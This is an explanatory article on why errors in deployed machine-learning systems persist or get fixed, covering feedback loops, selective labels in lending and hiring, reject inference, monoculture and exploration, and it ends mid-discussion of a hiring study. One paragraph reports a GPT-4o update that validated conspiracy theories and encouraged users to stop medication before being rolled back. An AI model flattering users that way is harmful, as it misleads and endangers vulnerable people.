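# When errors in deployed machine learning systems get corrected and when they entrench

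## How errors in a deployed model reach the people who can fix them

Machine learning makes a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes facts about a case (an applicant's income, the words of a post) and returns a number or a label. Banks use models to score loan applications, employers use them to rank CVs, and social media companies use them to choose what to show and what to remove. All of these models make mistakes. Some mistakes are gone within days of release, while others last for years or grow as the model is used. What happens to a mistake depends a lot on whether information about it reaches people who can change the model, and on how the model's use affects that information before it reaches them.

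### Training, use and retraining

A deployed model is a trained model whose outputs affect real people or decisions. The operator is the organisation that runs it and can change or withdraw it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the data feeds, the software that serves the predictions, the application that uses them and the staff who act on them. The model is often only a small part of the whole system, which makes it harder to trace where a fault came from.

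*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out the sequence in symbols, with a lender as one example. The lender wants to know an applicant's ability to repay but cannot observe it. It can measure features *x*, such as a credit score, and it has past records of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Training means choosing a function *f* so that *f*(*x*) is close to *y* across those records. In use, the lender computes a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*) for each new applicant and applies a decision rule, usually a threshold, such as lending only if *ŷ* is at least 0.9. Later the borrower repays or defaults, and the new pair (*x*, *y*) can join the training records.

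Operators retrain a model, fitting a new version on data gathered since the last one, because the world changes. But the model may also have changed that data. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data or people it is later trained on or used to assess. Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. For example, rainfall records are the same whatever a model forecast, so the data used to retrain it shows its errors accurately.

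### Three kinds of error

The first kind of error is a wrong prediction, which a single case rarely proves. If a model gives each of 100 applicants a 60 per cent chance of repaying and 60 of them repay, the prediction was sound, even for the 40 who did not. If 95 repay, the model understates the chances of such applicants.

A model can also predict the wrong target well. Operators often can't measure what they care about, so they train the model on a measurable proxy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) recounts the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. An algorithm that selected patients for extra care predicted their healthcare costs as a proxy for their health needs, and it selected far fewer Black patients than a measure of actual need would have. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have exposed the fault, because the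 model had learned to predict costs. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes the same problem in pretrial release decisions, where a model meant to predict crime learns to predict arrests.

Finally, the rule for acting on a prediction may be wrong even when the prediction and the target are fine. A lender might correctly estimate that an applicant has an 85 per cent chance of repaying but refuse her because its cut-off is 90 per cent, even though loans at 85 per cent would make money and serve borrowers well. A rule can also rely on predictions that the records don't support. *A Validity Perspective* points out that past data show outcomes only under the decisions actually taken. If a bank has always given newcomers small loans, their good repayment record is little evidence of how they would cope with large ones.

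Each kind of error needs a different repair. More and better data can correct wrong predictions. If the model was trained on the wrong target, though, retraining it with that data only makes it better at predicting that target. If the cut-off is wrong, the operator can change it without changing the model.

### The five steps, and one refused loan

Whatever its kind, an error has to get through five steps before anyone corrects it for good:

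1. The error leaves a trace, some record or event that a correct output would not have produced.
2. The trace reaches someone able to act on it.
3. That person traces it to the model, and rules out chance, a typing mistake or the staff who applied the output.
4. The operator has a reason to fix it.
5. The fix holds when new data arrive and the next version goes into use.

If a lender's model underestimates how likely people with short borrowing histories are to repay, the lender may refuse an applicant who would have repaid.

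Her case can stop at the first step because, without a loan, she has no repayment record, and nothing in the lender's data contradicts the prediction. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are recorded only for the people accepted. If the model had instead approved someone who then defaulted, the loss would have shown up in the accounts. Operators well beyond lending also have trouble with missing outcomes. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources reporting that the true outcomes arrive late or never, or that the operator's own corrective action removes them. The software gives no error message either, since a system can keep returning valid-looking answers while their quality falls.

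That leaves the applicant, who knows about the refusal and may suspect it was wrong. In the United States she can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bureau passes the complaint to the bank, which has to respond. The procedure does not require that the people who maintain the model see the complaint. Many applicants will not complain, because reporting is a nuisance or they do not know they can.

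Once a complaint reaches the right team, the third step is to find the cause, and this is where practitioners report the most trouble. Of the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues, 31 mention the difficulty of locating a fault among interconnected components, more than mention any other challenge. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the investigating by hand. Here the lender would have to decide whether the refusal came from a wrong income figure, the model, the cut-off or bad luck, and one case is not enough to settle that. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how many complaints together could settle it. The method compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of all applicants. Suppose people with short borrowing histories make up 10 per cent of applicants and 17.5 per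 cent of complainants, a ratio β of 1.75. If they complain at most *b* = 1.25 times as readily as applicants in general, relative to the harm they suffer, their true rate of harm is at least β/*b* = 1.4 times the average.

The method requires an assumed value for *b*, which can't be determined from the complaints. Still, it worked quickly on real medical data. Given American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, however. The method also needs someone to collect the complaints about a model in one place, and Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that does this for AI.

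At the fourth step the lender may know about the error and leave it. The lender loses the interest this applicant would have paid, but that loss does not appear on any statement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects the views of government, industry and academic participants at three workshops. Some of them said that makers and deployers of AI lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to the people affected, and lack incentives to report incidents. These anonymous opinions come from people close to the work, but they do not measure how often operators leave known errors uncorrected.

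The fix can also fail. If the lender adds a few points by hand to the score of everyone with a short history, then retrains the next year on records with hardly any such borrowers, the low scores may return. Baumann warns about quick fixes like this, which temporarily lower a measured disparity but leave its source in place. It is hard to tell from published evidence how often repairs last. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live use.

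Some errors do get fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. They posted examples online, and about a week later OpenAI restored the earlier version. Dai, Raji and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because the fault affected users of every kind and produced posts that spread. Restoring the old version was also easy. A fault that affects only people with short borrowing histories has none of these advantages.

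### Correcting a case and correcting a model

The lender can review the file again and grant the loan, which is cheaper than changing the model. This case-level correction reverses one wrong decision but leaves the model unchanged, so the next applicant with the same features gets the same refusal. Model-level correction changes the model, its data or its rules so that the error stops recurring.

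An organisation can handle individual cases diligently without ever changing the model. The American complaint database works roughly this way, since its procedure is designed to get each complainant an answer. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had resulted from its combined data, although several academic teams have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together. The US vaccine reporting system also collects individual reports, but its administrators look for side effects that turn up unusually often, so a single report matters mainly as part of a count.

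An error is entrenched, rather than just uncorrected, if the model's own use makes it persist or grow, or if it outlasts an attempt to remove it. The model's use is responsible if the error would have faded or stayed smaller had the same model run for the same period with everyone ignoring its outputs. In the refused applicant's case, if the lender had ignored the model and lent to people like her, their repayments would have entered the records and raised the next version's predictions. By contrast, a model might underestimate delivery times for one depot because of a mistyped postcode that nobody checks. The parcels arrive late whatever the model predicts, so this error is only neglected. It would become entrenched if someone corrected the postcode and an automatic data feed kept restoring the old one.

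### Five feedback loops

An operator's decisions can act back on the process at several points, and Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the point affected. They checked the scheme against 24 papers and found five types:

- **Sampling loop** (who turns up): people with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so its new training data come increasingly from native speakers.
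- **Individual loop** (what people are actually like): a news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions towards the articles it selects.
- **Feature loop** (what the model can measure about them): a borrower who gets a loan and repays it has a higher credit score at the next application.
- **Outcome loop** (what happens to them): a lender charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.
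- **Model loop** (what the next version learns from): a hiring model learns how well candidates perform only from the ones the company hired.

Several loops can run at once, and all five can occur in lending. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that change what they predict, notes that a loop's effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time, which limits what testing before release can reveal.

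A feedback loop can shrink an error as well as enlarge it. Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of loop on an imaginary platform that has 1,000 users in two groups and repeatedly decides whether to recommend a particular item. In the sampling simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 rounds. In the outcome simulation, the recommendation made a click more likely, and a model that began without bias came to misjudge both groups' interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the feature simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but each round added accurate information about what those users liked, and the error was close to zero after 50,000 rounds.

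Because the researchers chose these mechanisms, the results show what loops can do but not how often real ones do it. The model loop is perhaps the most instructive, because the error lasted a long time and then went away. Only users who received the recommendation produced new data, so the model soon predicted the keener group well but stayed wrong about the other group, which seldom received one. It eventually improved because noise in the records pushed a few users from that second group over the cut-off, and their responses corrected the model. A lender with clean records and a strict cut-off would get less of this corrective data.

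## Lending and hiring: outcomes known only for the people accepted

A lender wants to know P(repaid | features), the chance that an applicant with given features would repay a loan. Because refused applicants leave no repayment records, it can directly estimate only P(repaid | features, approved), the chance for applicants with those features whom it approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant turns up for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

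When a model alone decides who gets a loan, by a fixed cut-off on its own score, the probability of repayment for the kinds of applicant it approves is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. There are no repayment records for the kinds it refuses, so any prediction about them extrapolates from other people. When a loan officer also has a say, the two probabilities can differ even for applicants with the same recorded features, because the officer might approve the one who mentions savings that the form doesn't ask about. Approved applicants will then repay more often than refused applicants with the same recorded features would have, and a model trained only on approved applicants will be too optimistic about the refused ones.

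### The same error in two directions

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and 90 per cent of each group would repay. The lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $800 on each default. It therefore breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay, and it approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent according to its model. The model correctly gives group A applicants a 90 per cent chance but gives group B applicants only 70 per cent. The last row of the table shows the opposite error, where the model gives group B applicants a 90 per cent chance but only 70 per cent would repay.

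| | Would repay | Model's score | Decision | Defaults expected | Defaults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 90% | Approve all 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Group B, underrated | 90% | 70% | Refuse all 500 | none | none |
| Group B, overrated | 70% | 90% | Approve all 500 | 50 | 150 |

When the model underrates group B, its measured accuracy looks perfect. The lender expected 50 defaults among its borrowers and got 50. In group B, 450 people who would have repaid were refused loans, so no record contradicts their score. Retraining adds 500 new records from group A and none from group B, so the 70 per cent estimate for group B still rests on whatever older data produced it. A lender ten times the size would only become more certain about group A. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating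 a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve on.

When the model overrates group B, the lender sees 150 defaults instead of the 50 it expected. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 15, so the lender knows something is wrong. Retraining lowers group B's score to about 70 per cent, and the lender stops approving the group.

The two errors cost the lender the same amount. Refusing a group B that would have repaid at 90 per cent gives up $50,000 of profit (450 × $200 − 50 × $800). Approving a group B that repays at 70 per cent loses $50,000. Only the loss from approving appears in the accounts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a cost table for lending and hiring in which a refusal costs the decision-maker nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. This is accurate bookkeeping, but it omits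 the lost business.

Once the lender has corrected its overestimate of group B and stopped approving them, it has no way to find out if their repayment rate later rises to 90 per cent. Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose a lender tries out a new type of borrower with 20 loans, and the true repayment rate is 90 per cent. The chance that four or more of the 20 default, giving an observed repayment rate of 80 per cent or lower, is about 13 per cent. If the lender stops lending to them because of that figure, it never collects the records that would have corrected it. If good luck makes a bad type of borrower look safe, the lender keeps lending and discovers the mistake when they default. So even a lender that starts with no bias can accumulate wrong refusals over time.

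A common fairness check, equality of opportunity, fails for the same reason. It requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group. Suppose each group has 450 people who would repay, and the lender approves all 450 in group A but only 45 in group B, so the true shares are 100 and 10 per cent. The lender can identify creditworthy people only from repaid loans, and everyone who repaid a loan had been approved, so it calculates 100 per cent for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap between groups' approval rates is always zero when the lender measures it on accepted people, whatever the true gap.

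### How much was missing at LendingClub

In real lending, the missing outcomes can far outnumber the recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses public records of 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans with a known outcome, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. For the other 337,277 applications, 86 per cent of the total, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. If all of them would have repaid, the default rate across all applicants would be 2.2 per cent. If none would have, it would be 88.6 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions that go beyond the repayment records.

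For more than half of the refused applications, there was no similar borrower to compare with. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants whose credit scores fell below its minimum of 660, or to the 23,097 who had no usable score. The other 133,277 refused applicants had scores in the range where it did lend, but it may have turned them down for reasons that made them worse risks than funded borrowers with the same score.

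Missing outcomes can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Mansouri compared three models: logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes; a version of it that counted every default twice; and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The measure was average squared error on the worst 5 per cent of predictions, where lower is better. On funded loans alone, the double-counting model was best at 0.661, against 0.795 for boosting and 0.801 for ordinary logistic regression. With estimates for all applicants, boosting was best at 0.733 and the double-counting model was worst at 0.813.

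Those estimates assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as funded borrowers with the same recorded features, and they extend the pattern to scores below 660, where there were no loans. They probably also favour boosting, because Mansouri filled in the missing outcomes with a model of the same type. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that boosting was the best choice, but better evidence that a ranking based on funded loans can be wrong.

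Mansouri also ran a test that needs no guesses about refused applicants. He took the funded loans, whose outcomes he knew, and hid about 55 per cent of them, with defaults more likely to be hidden than repayments. He then tried to rank pairs of models 120 times. When he assumed that hidden loans were like visible ones, he got an answer every time, but 16 were wrong. The odds of default actually differed between the two groups by a factor of three, which a real lender would not know. When he allowed for a difference of that size, he got no wrong answers but could settle only 37 comparisons.

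### Retraining that runs to an extreme

Retraining leaves the error unchanged in the two-group example, but it can also make an error much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders that repeatedly retrain their models on the people they accept. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts, as when applicants alter their finances to suit a lender's model. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model under some conditions, but it assumed that the operator sees everyone's outcome. The paper gives an example in which dropping that assumption is enough to ruin the model.

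In lending terms, every applicant in the example would repay. Ten per cent have long credit histories (*x* = 1) and 90 per cent have short ones (*x* = −1). The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum *B*. It estimates an applicant's probability of repaying as 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)), and the lender approves anyone with θ*x* of at least 0.

If the lender could see every outcome, the best setting would be θ = 0. Raising θ improves the predictions for people with long histories but worsens them for the much larger number with short ones. At θ = 0 the model gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of repaying, which is too low, but the lender still approves them all.

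Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It approves only people with long histories, and they all repay. A higher θ fits those records better, and the data contain no records of people with short histories to offset this. One round of retraining therefore raises θ to *B*. If *B* is 5, the model gives people with long histories a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and people with short histories a 0.7 per cent chance, although everyone with a short history would also repay.

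Nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so all the harm comes from the missing outcomes. But the model is unusually rigid, since it can't raise its estimate for one group without lowering its estimate for the other. A model with a separate estimate for each group would behave more like the one in the two-group example, where the old error persists. The proof shows how badly retraining on accepted cases can go wrong, but not how often it does. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against near-worst-case outcomes for the refused applicants, within a range that the lender must find a way to set.

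### What funded loans can show

Lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whom to approve. If a model overestimates someone's risk but the lender charges her a higher rate instead of refusing her, she still produces a repayment record. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used such records to audit a large American fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans online with no human involvement. Their data covered 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, with monthly repayments and all the features in the lender's risk model. They reasoned that if the lender priced risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, so unusually high profits from one group would suggest that the lender had overcharged it for its risk.

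They measured profit as the annual return on the money lent, allowing for when repayments arrived. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, and loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Given how people repaid, the lender charged women relatively high rates and Black borrowers relatively low ones. Comparing default rates would have been less informative, because a lender that correctly approves everyone with a default risk below 10 per cent may still see more defaults in one group if more of that group's approved members are close to the limit.

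The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same features, without race or gender. The substitute slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's own score probably had the same faults, because among people paying the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers. The researchers also checked whether the lender had deliberately accepted lower returns from safer groups, and found that its target returns were higher for Black borrowers and for men.

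The profit figures describe people who got loans, so they require no assumptions about applicants the lender refused. They do depend on the platform's guesses about race and gender, which it based on names and locations because American law bars lenders from collecting this information for such loans. The figures also cover only pricing, so a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, charge the others fair rates and still pass the test, as Coots and colleagues point out.

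Their figures for approvals are much less certain. They calculated that a model using race and gender would raise the approval rate by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower it by 3 points for Black applicants. These decisions were simulated, so nobody has seen whether the newly approved women would repay. American fair-lending law would also forbid the lender to use such a model.

### Thin files and noisier scores

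A credit score can be too high or too low for a whole group, but it can also be noisy, meaning that it distinguishes poorly between good and bad risks within the group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this noise in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, using records on 50 million consumers from 2009 to 2017. For refused mortgage applicants, they used repayment records on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if, two years after applying, he was at least 90 days behind on one of these debts.

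The main measure was AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Much of the difference came from thin files, meaning credit records with few loans or few years of history. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in file thickness, past defaults and the mix of loans explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models, but the gap barely changed whether they fitted a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that both groups counted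 equally.

The audit by Coots and colleagues also found that adding race and gender to their model corrected its average error for each group but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. Knowing applicants' race and gender shifts the estimates for everyone in a group, but does little to distinguish those who will repay from those who won't.

Noise causes wrong refusals even if the lender allows for it. In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, the lender combines an applicant's score *s* with the average for her group, *μ*:

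estimate = (*h* × *s* + *h*₀ × *μ*) / (*h* + *h*₀)

Here *h* is the precision of the score, which falls as its noise increases, and *h*₀ is higher when members of the group differ less from one another. Suppose the group's average is 60, the cut-off is 70 and an applicant scores 90. If *h* equals *h*₀, the estimate is 75 and the lender approves her. If the score is noisier, so that *h* is a third of *h*₀, the same score gives an estimate of 67.5 and the lender refuses her.

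An applicant who is refused a mortgage can't add one to her credit file, so the next lender has less information about her. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, meaning that unequal access to credit at one time produces unequal credit records later. It would be a clear case of entrenchment, but they infer it from the link between thin files and noisy scores and did not measure it across successive applications. Lenders could break the cycle by lending to some low scorers and seeing who repays. Some fintech companies already do this, according to Blattner in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article.

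The gap in accuracy depends on using default on other debts as a proxy for whether someone would have defaulted on the mortgage. The two were highly correlated among approved applicants, but refused applicants might be different, if only because they never had to make the mortgage payments.

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson need stronger assumptions. They assume that default risk and noise both follow bell curves and that competition leaves lenders with no profit. Under these assumptions, making scores equally precise would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. The rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points.

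Some evidence for it comes from applicants near the cut-off. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law that encourages lending in poorer areas. The extra loans show how often people who would normally just miss out default. About 6.9 per cent of the minority borrowers in this group defaulted, compared with 6.3 per cent of the others. Applicants far below the cut-off don't get loans even then, so the estimates of their risk depend on the assumed curves.

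### Why hiring is harder

Employers have the same problem with worse data, although this conclusion is drawn from how hiring works and is supported by less measurement than the lending results. One reason is that employers see fewer outcomes. LendingClub funded about one application in seven in 2012, whereas an employer that hires one applicant in 100 sees job performance for only 1 per cent of them, and may hire only a few people for each kind of job. Suppose a model predicts that 10 per cent of a certain type of candidate will perform badly, but the true figure is 30 per cent. The error would be obvious after 500 hires, but with ten hires there is about a 15 per cent chance that at most one performs badly, which would be in line with the model's prediction.

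Those few outcomes also arrive late. A borrower can miss a payment within weeks, but an employer may wait a year for a performance review, and the model can screen thousands of other applicants in the meantime. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), automated decision systems may fail to account for delayed outcomes and proxies, among other things, when their makers concentrate on predictive accuracy.

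Wrong refusals are also harder to notice in hiring than in lending. A lender that refuses too many people ends up with fewer loans and may wonder why. An employer usually fills the job with someone else, who may do it well enough, so there is no vacancy to make the employer question the rejection. Blattner and Nelson's method for mortgages isn't available either, because employers generally have no shared record of how the people they rejected performed elsewhere, whereas credit bureaus record how refused applicants handle loans from other lenders.

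Even the outcomes employers see are partly matters of opinion. A lender's accounts record whether a borrower repaid, but job performance is often measured by a manager's rating. If managers share the preferences of the recruiters whose past choices trained the model, as a later account of Amazon's recruiting tool will illustrate, they may rate the people it selects highly whatever the quality of their work. A bad hire can then be recorded as a success, unlike a bad loan, which shows up as a default. Retraining on these ratings would make the model favour similar candidates more strongly.

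## How lenders, employers and platforms can recover the missing outcomes

A lender can check its refusals by estimating whether the refused applicants would have repaid, finding out how they repaid another lender, or lending to some of them and waiting to see whether they repay. Estimating is the cheapest method but gives the weakest evidence. Lending gives the strongest evidence but risks the lender's own money.

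### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders call these estimates reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict what the refused ones would have done, and adds the predictions to its records as if they were real outcomes. This would not correct the error for group B in the earlier example, where the model gave the 500 applicants a 70 per cent chance of repaying although 90 per cent would have repaid. The lender would fill in 350 repayments and 150 defaults, and a model retrained on those figures would estimate 70 per cent again.

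*Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), a review of the methods, concluded that the features of refused applicants can improve the estimates only if the lender makes further assumptions. A lender can know the age, income and address of everyone in group B without knowing how often such people repay.

One sufficient assumption is that the lender has a shadow variable, a fact that helps to predict repayment but had no influence on who got a loan. Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers who repay have kept the same phone number for five years, against 20 per cent of those who default. If the lender ignored phone numbers and everything closely tied to them, the same percentages should hold among refused applicants who would have repaid or defaulted. So if 56 per cent of refused applicants have kept their number, 90 per cent of all refused applicants would have repaid (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56).

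Such a fact is hard to find. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a German bank's records that he and others had studied in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants using 13 characteristics, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The earlier analysis used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had the least influence on acceptance. But it barely predicted repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual standard is 10. Only the credit bureau score met that standard, and it was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker also found no usable shadow variable in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. A lender that selects people by their chance of repaying will use whatever predicts repayment, so no suitable variable is left.

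Reject inference can even make a model look better while it gets worse. Bücker cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that accuracy can rise over repeated retraining while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches, collapses. On the German bank's figures, for example, a model that predicted repayment for every borrower would have 96 per cent accuracy but zero recall, because it would catch no defaulters.

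In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful method that fills in outcomes for only some refused applicants, and a way to correct the lender's estimate of how well a model will perform on all applicants. They judged the second much more promising, so a lender may do better to evaluate its model accurately than to train it on guessed outcomes.

### Outcomes from other lenders and employers

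A lender has less need to guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid if that applicant borrowed elsewhere. Blattner and Nelson used repayment of other debts to judge refused mortgage applicants. They could do this for nearly all of them because more than 90 per cent of the applicants in their sample had at least one loan or card on file. The method works only if another lender approved the applicant and shared its records.

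Recovering outcomes from credit bureau records also depends on lenders making different mistakes. Suppose five lenders judge applicants independently and each wrongly refuses 30 per cent of the good ones. Only about one in 400 good applicants will be refused by all five. If the lenders all use one model, they will all refuse the same 30 per cent, and none of those people will produce a repayment record for a credit bureau to collect.

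Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar models by many organisations. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in theory that companies can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial models and found that some people got a wrong result from all of them. Improving individual models rarely reduced the number of such people.

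Hiring is a likely place for this, because many employers buy their screening from the same few companies. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of one of these companies, pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics trains a model for each employer to distinguish how its current staff play from how random people in the database play. An applicant's results stay on file for 330 days, so one set of games can affect many applications.

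Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If refusals were independent and happened at the overall rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation, but almost no one would have if refusals were independent. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more exactly from each job's own refusal rate and also found more people refused everywhere than independent refusals would produce.

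Those refusals may have been correct, however. Ten accurate recruiters working independently would all turn down someone who suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared the refusals with those from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and the refusals looked independent. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't separate the errors of related models from real differences between applicants.

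A simulation suggests that few people are shut out completely. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for hundreds of jobs. When the simulated applicants tried only jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being refused every time below 0.1 per cent. If refusals were independent, they would have needed 10. An applicant may suspect that one vendor's software is turning him down everywhere, as in the Workday lawsuit described later, but no single employer's records would show it.

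Similar problems may arise when employers rank CVs with large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when every company used models from the same maker, or when they all used the latest models, than when they used models picked at random. The simulation didn't account for who was suited to the job.

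*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out the argument that people excluded everywhere have a reasonable complaint if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. If the number of jobs is fixed, using a variety of models might only change who is excluded. But it would still give employers better evidence, because each model would get some people hired whom the others would have rejected, and employers could see how they did.

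### Lending to 25 of the people refused

If no other lender has accepted group B, the lender can do so itself. This is exploration, which means deliberately making some decisions that go against the model's output to learn their outcomes. Suppose the lender approves 25 of the 500 refused applicants, chosen at random.

If 90 per cent of the 25 borrowers repay, the result is 20 percentage points above the model's estimate of 70 per cent. Chance typically moves such a result by about one standard error, which here is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9.2 points, so the result is about 2.2 standard errors above the estimate. If the true rate were 70 per cent, 22 or more of the 25 would repay only about 3 per cent of the time.

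The lender also needs to know whether the repayment rate is above its break-even point of 80 per cent, and 25 loans give weaker evidence of that. Suppose it will open lending to group B if at least 21 of the 25 borrowers repay. As before, it earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $800 on each default.

| True repayment rate | Expected defaults | Expected result of the trial | Chance that at least 21 repay |
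|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.5 | $2,500 loss | 9% |
| 80% | 5 | Break even | 42% |
| 90% | 2.5 | $2,500 profit | 90% |

If the true rate is either 70 or 90 per cent, the lender will make the right decision about nine times in ten. If another 500 similar people apply next year, approving them all would earn $50,000 at the higher rate and lose $50,000 at the lower one. Counting the trial and that year, the trial is worth running if the lender thinks the higher rate has more than about a 13 per cent chance of being the true one.

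The random choice matters because if a loan officer picks the 25 most promising applicants, their repayments are poor evidence about the other 475. When the lender retrains its model, each of the 25 records should count 20 times because it represents 20 applicants.

### Favouring the people a model is unsure about

A random trial spends some loans on people whose outcomes the model already predicts well. An upper-confidence-bound rule concentrates on uncertain cases by ranking applicants on

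score = estimate + *α* × uncertainty

If *α* is 1.96 and uncertainty is measured in standard errors, the score is the top of the 95 per cent range around the estimate. If the 70 per cent estimate for group B came from 20 old loans, its standard error would be about 10 points and its score about 90 per cent, so the lender would approve. The uncertainty would shrink as results arrived, and approvals would continue only if enough borrowers repaid.

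If the estimate came from 2,000 old loans, however, the score would be only 72 per cent and the lender would keep refusing applicants. That makes sense if the past borrowers resembled today's applicants. But if the loans dated from a recession, the rule would preserve the error, while a random trial could still reveal it.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this kind of rule on 88,666 past applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a standard model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would get the job if interviewed. A second model added a bonus to these predictions for applicants whose features were unusual in the training data.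 Each model then chose as many applicants from January 2018 to April 2019 as the recruiters had interviewed, and was retrained during that period.

The company had never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how they would have done. They first looked only at interviewed applicants. Those with higher scores from either model were more likely to get the job, while the recruiters' own preferences were almost unrelated to who got it. They then estimated results for everyone the models chose by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants of a type that recruiters usually passed over. If applicants of that type had a one in 20 chance of an interview, each one interviewed counted as 20.

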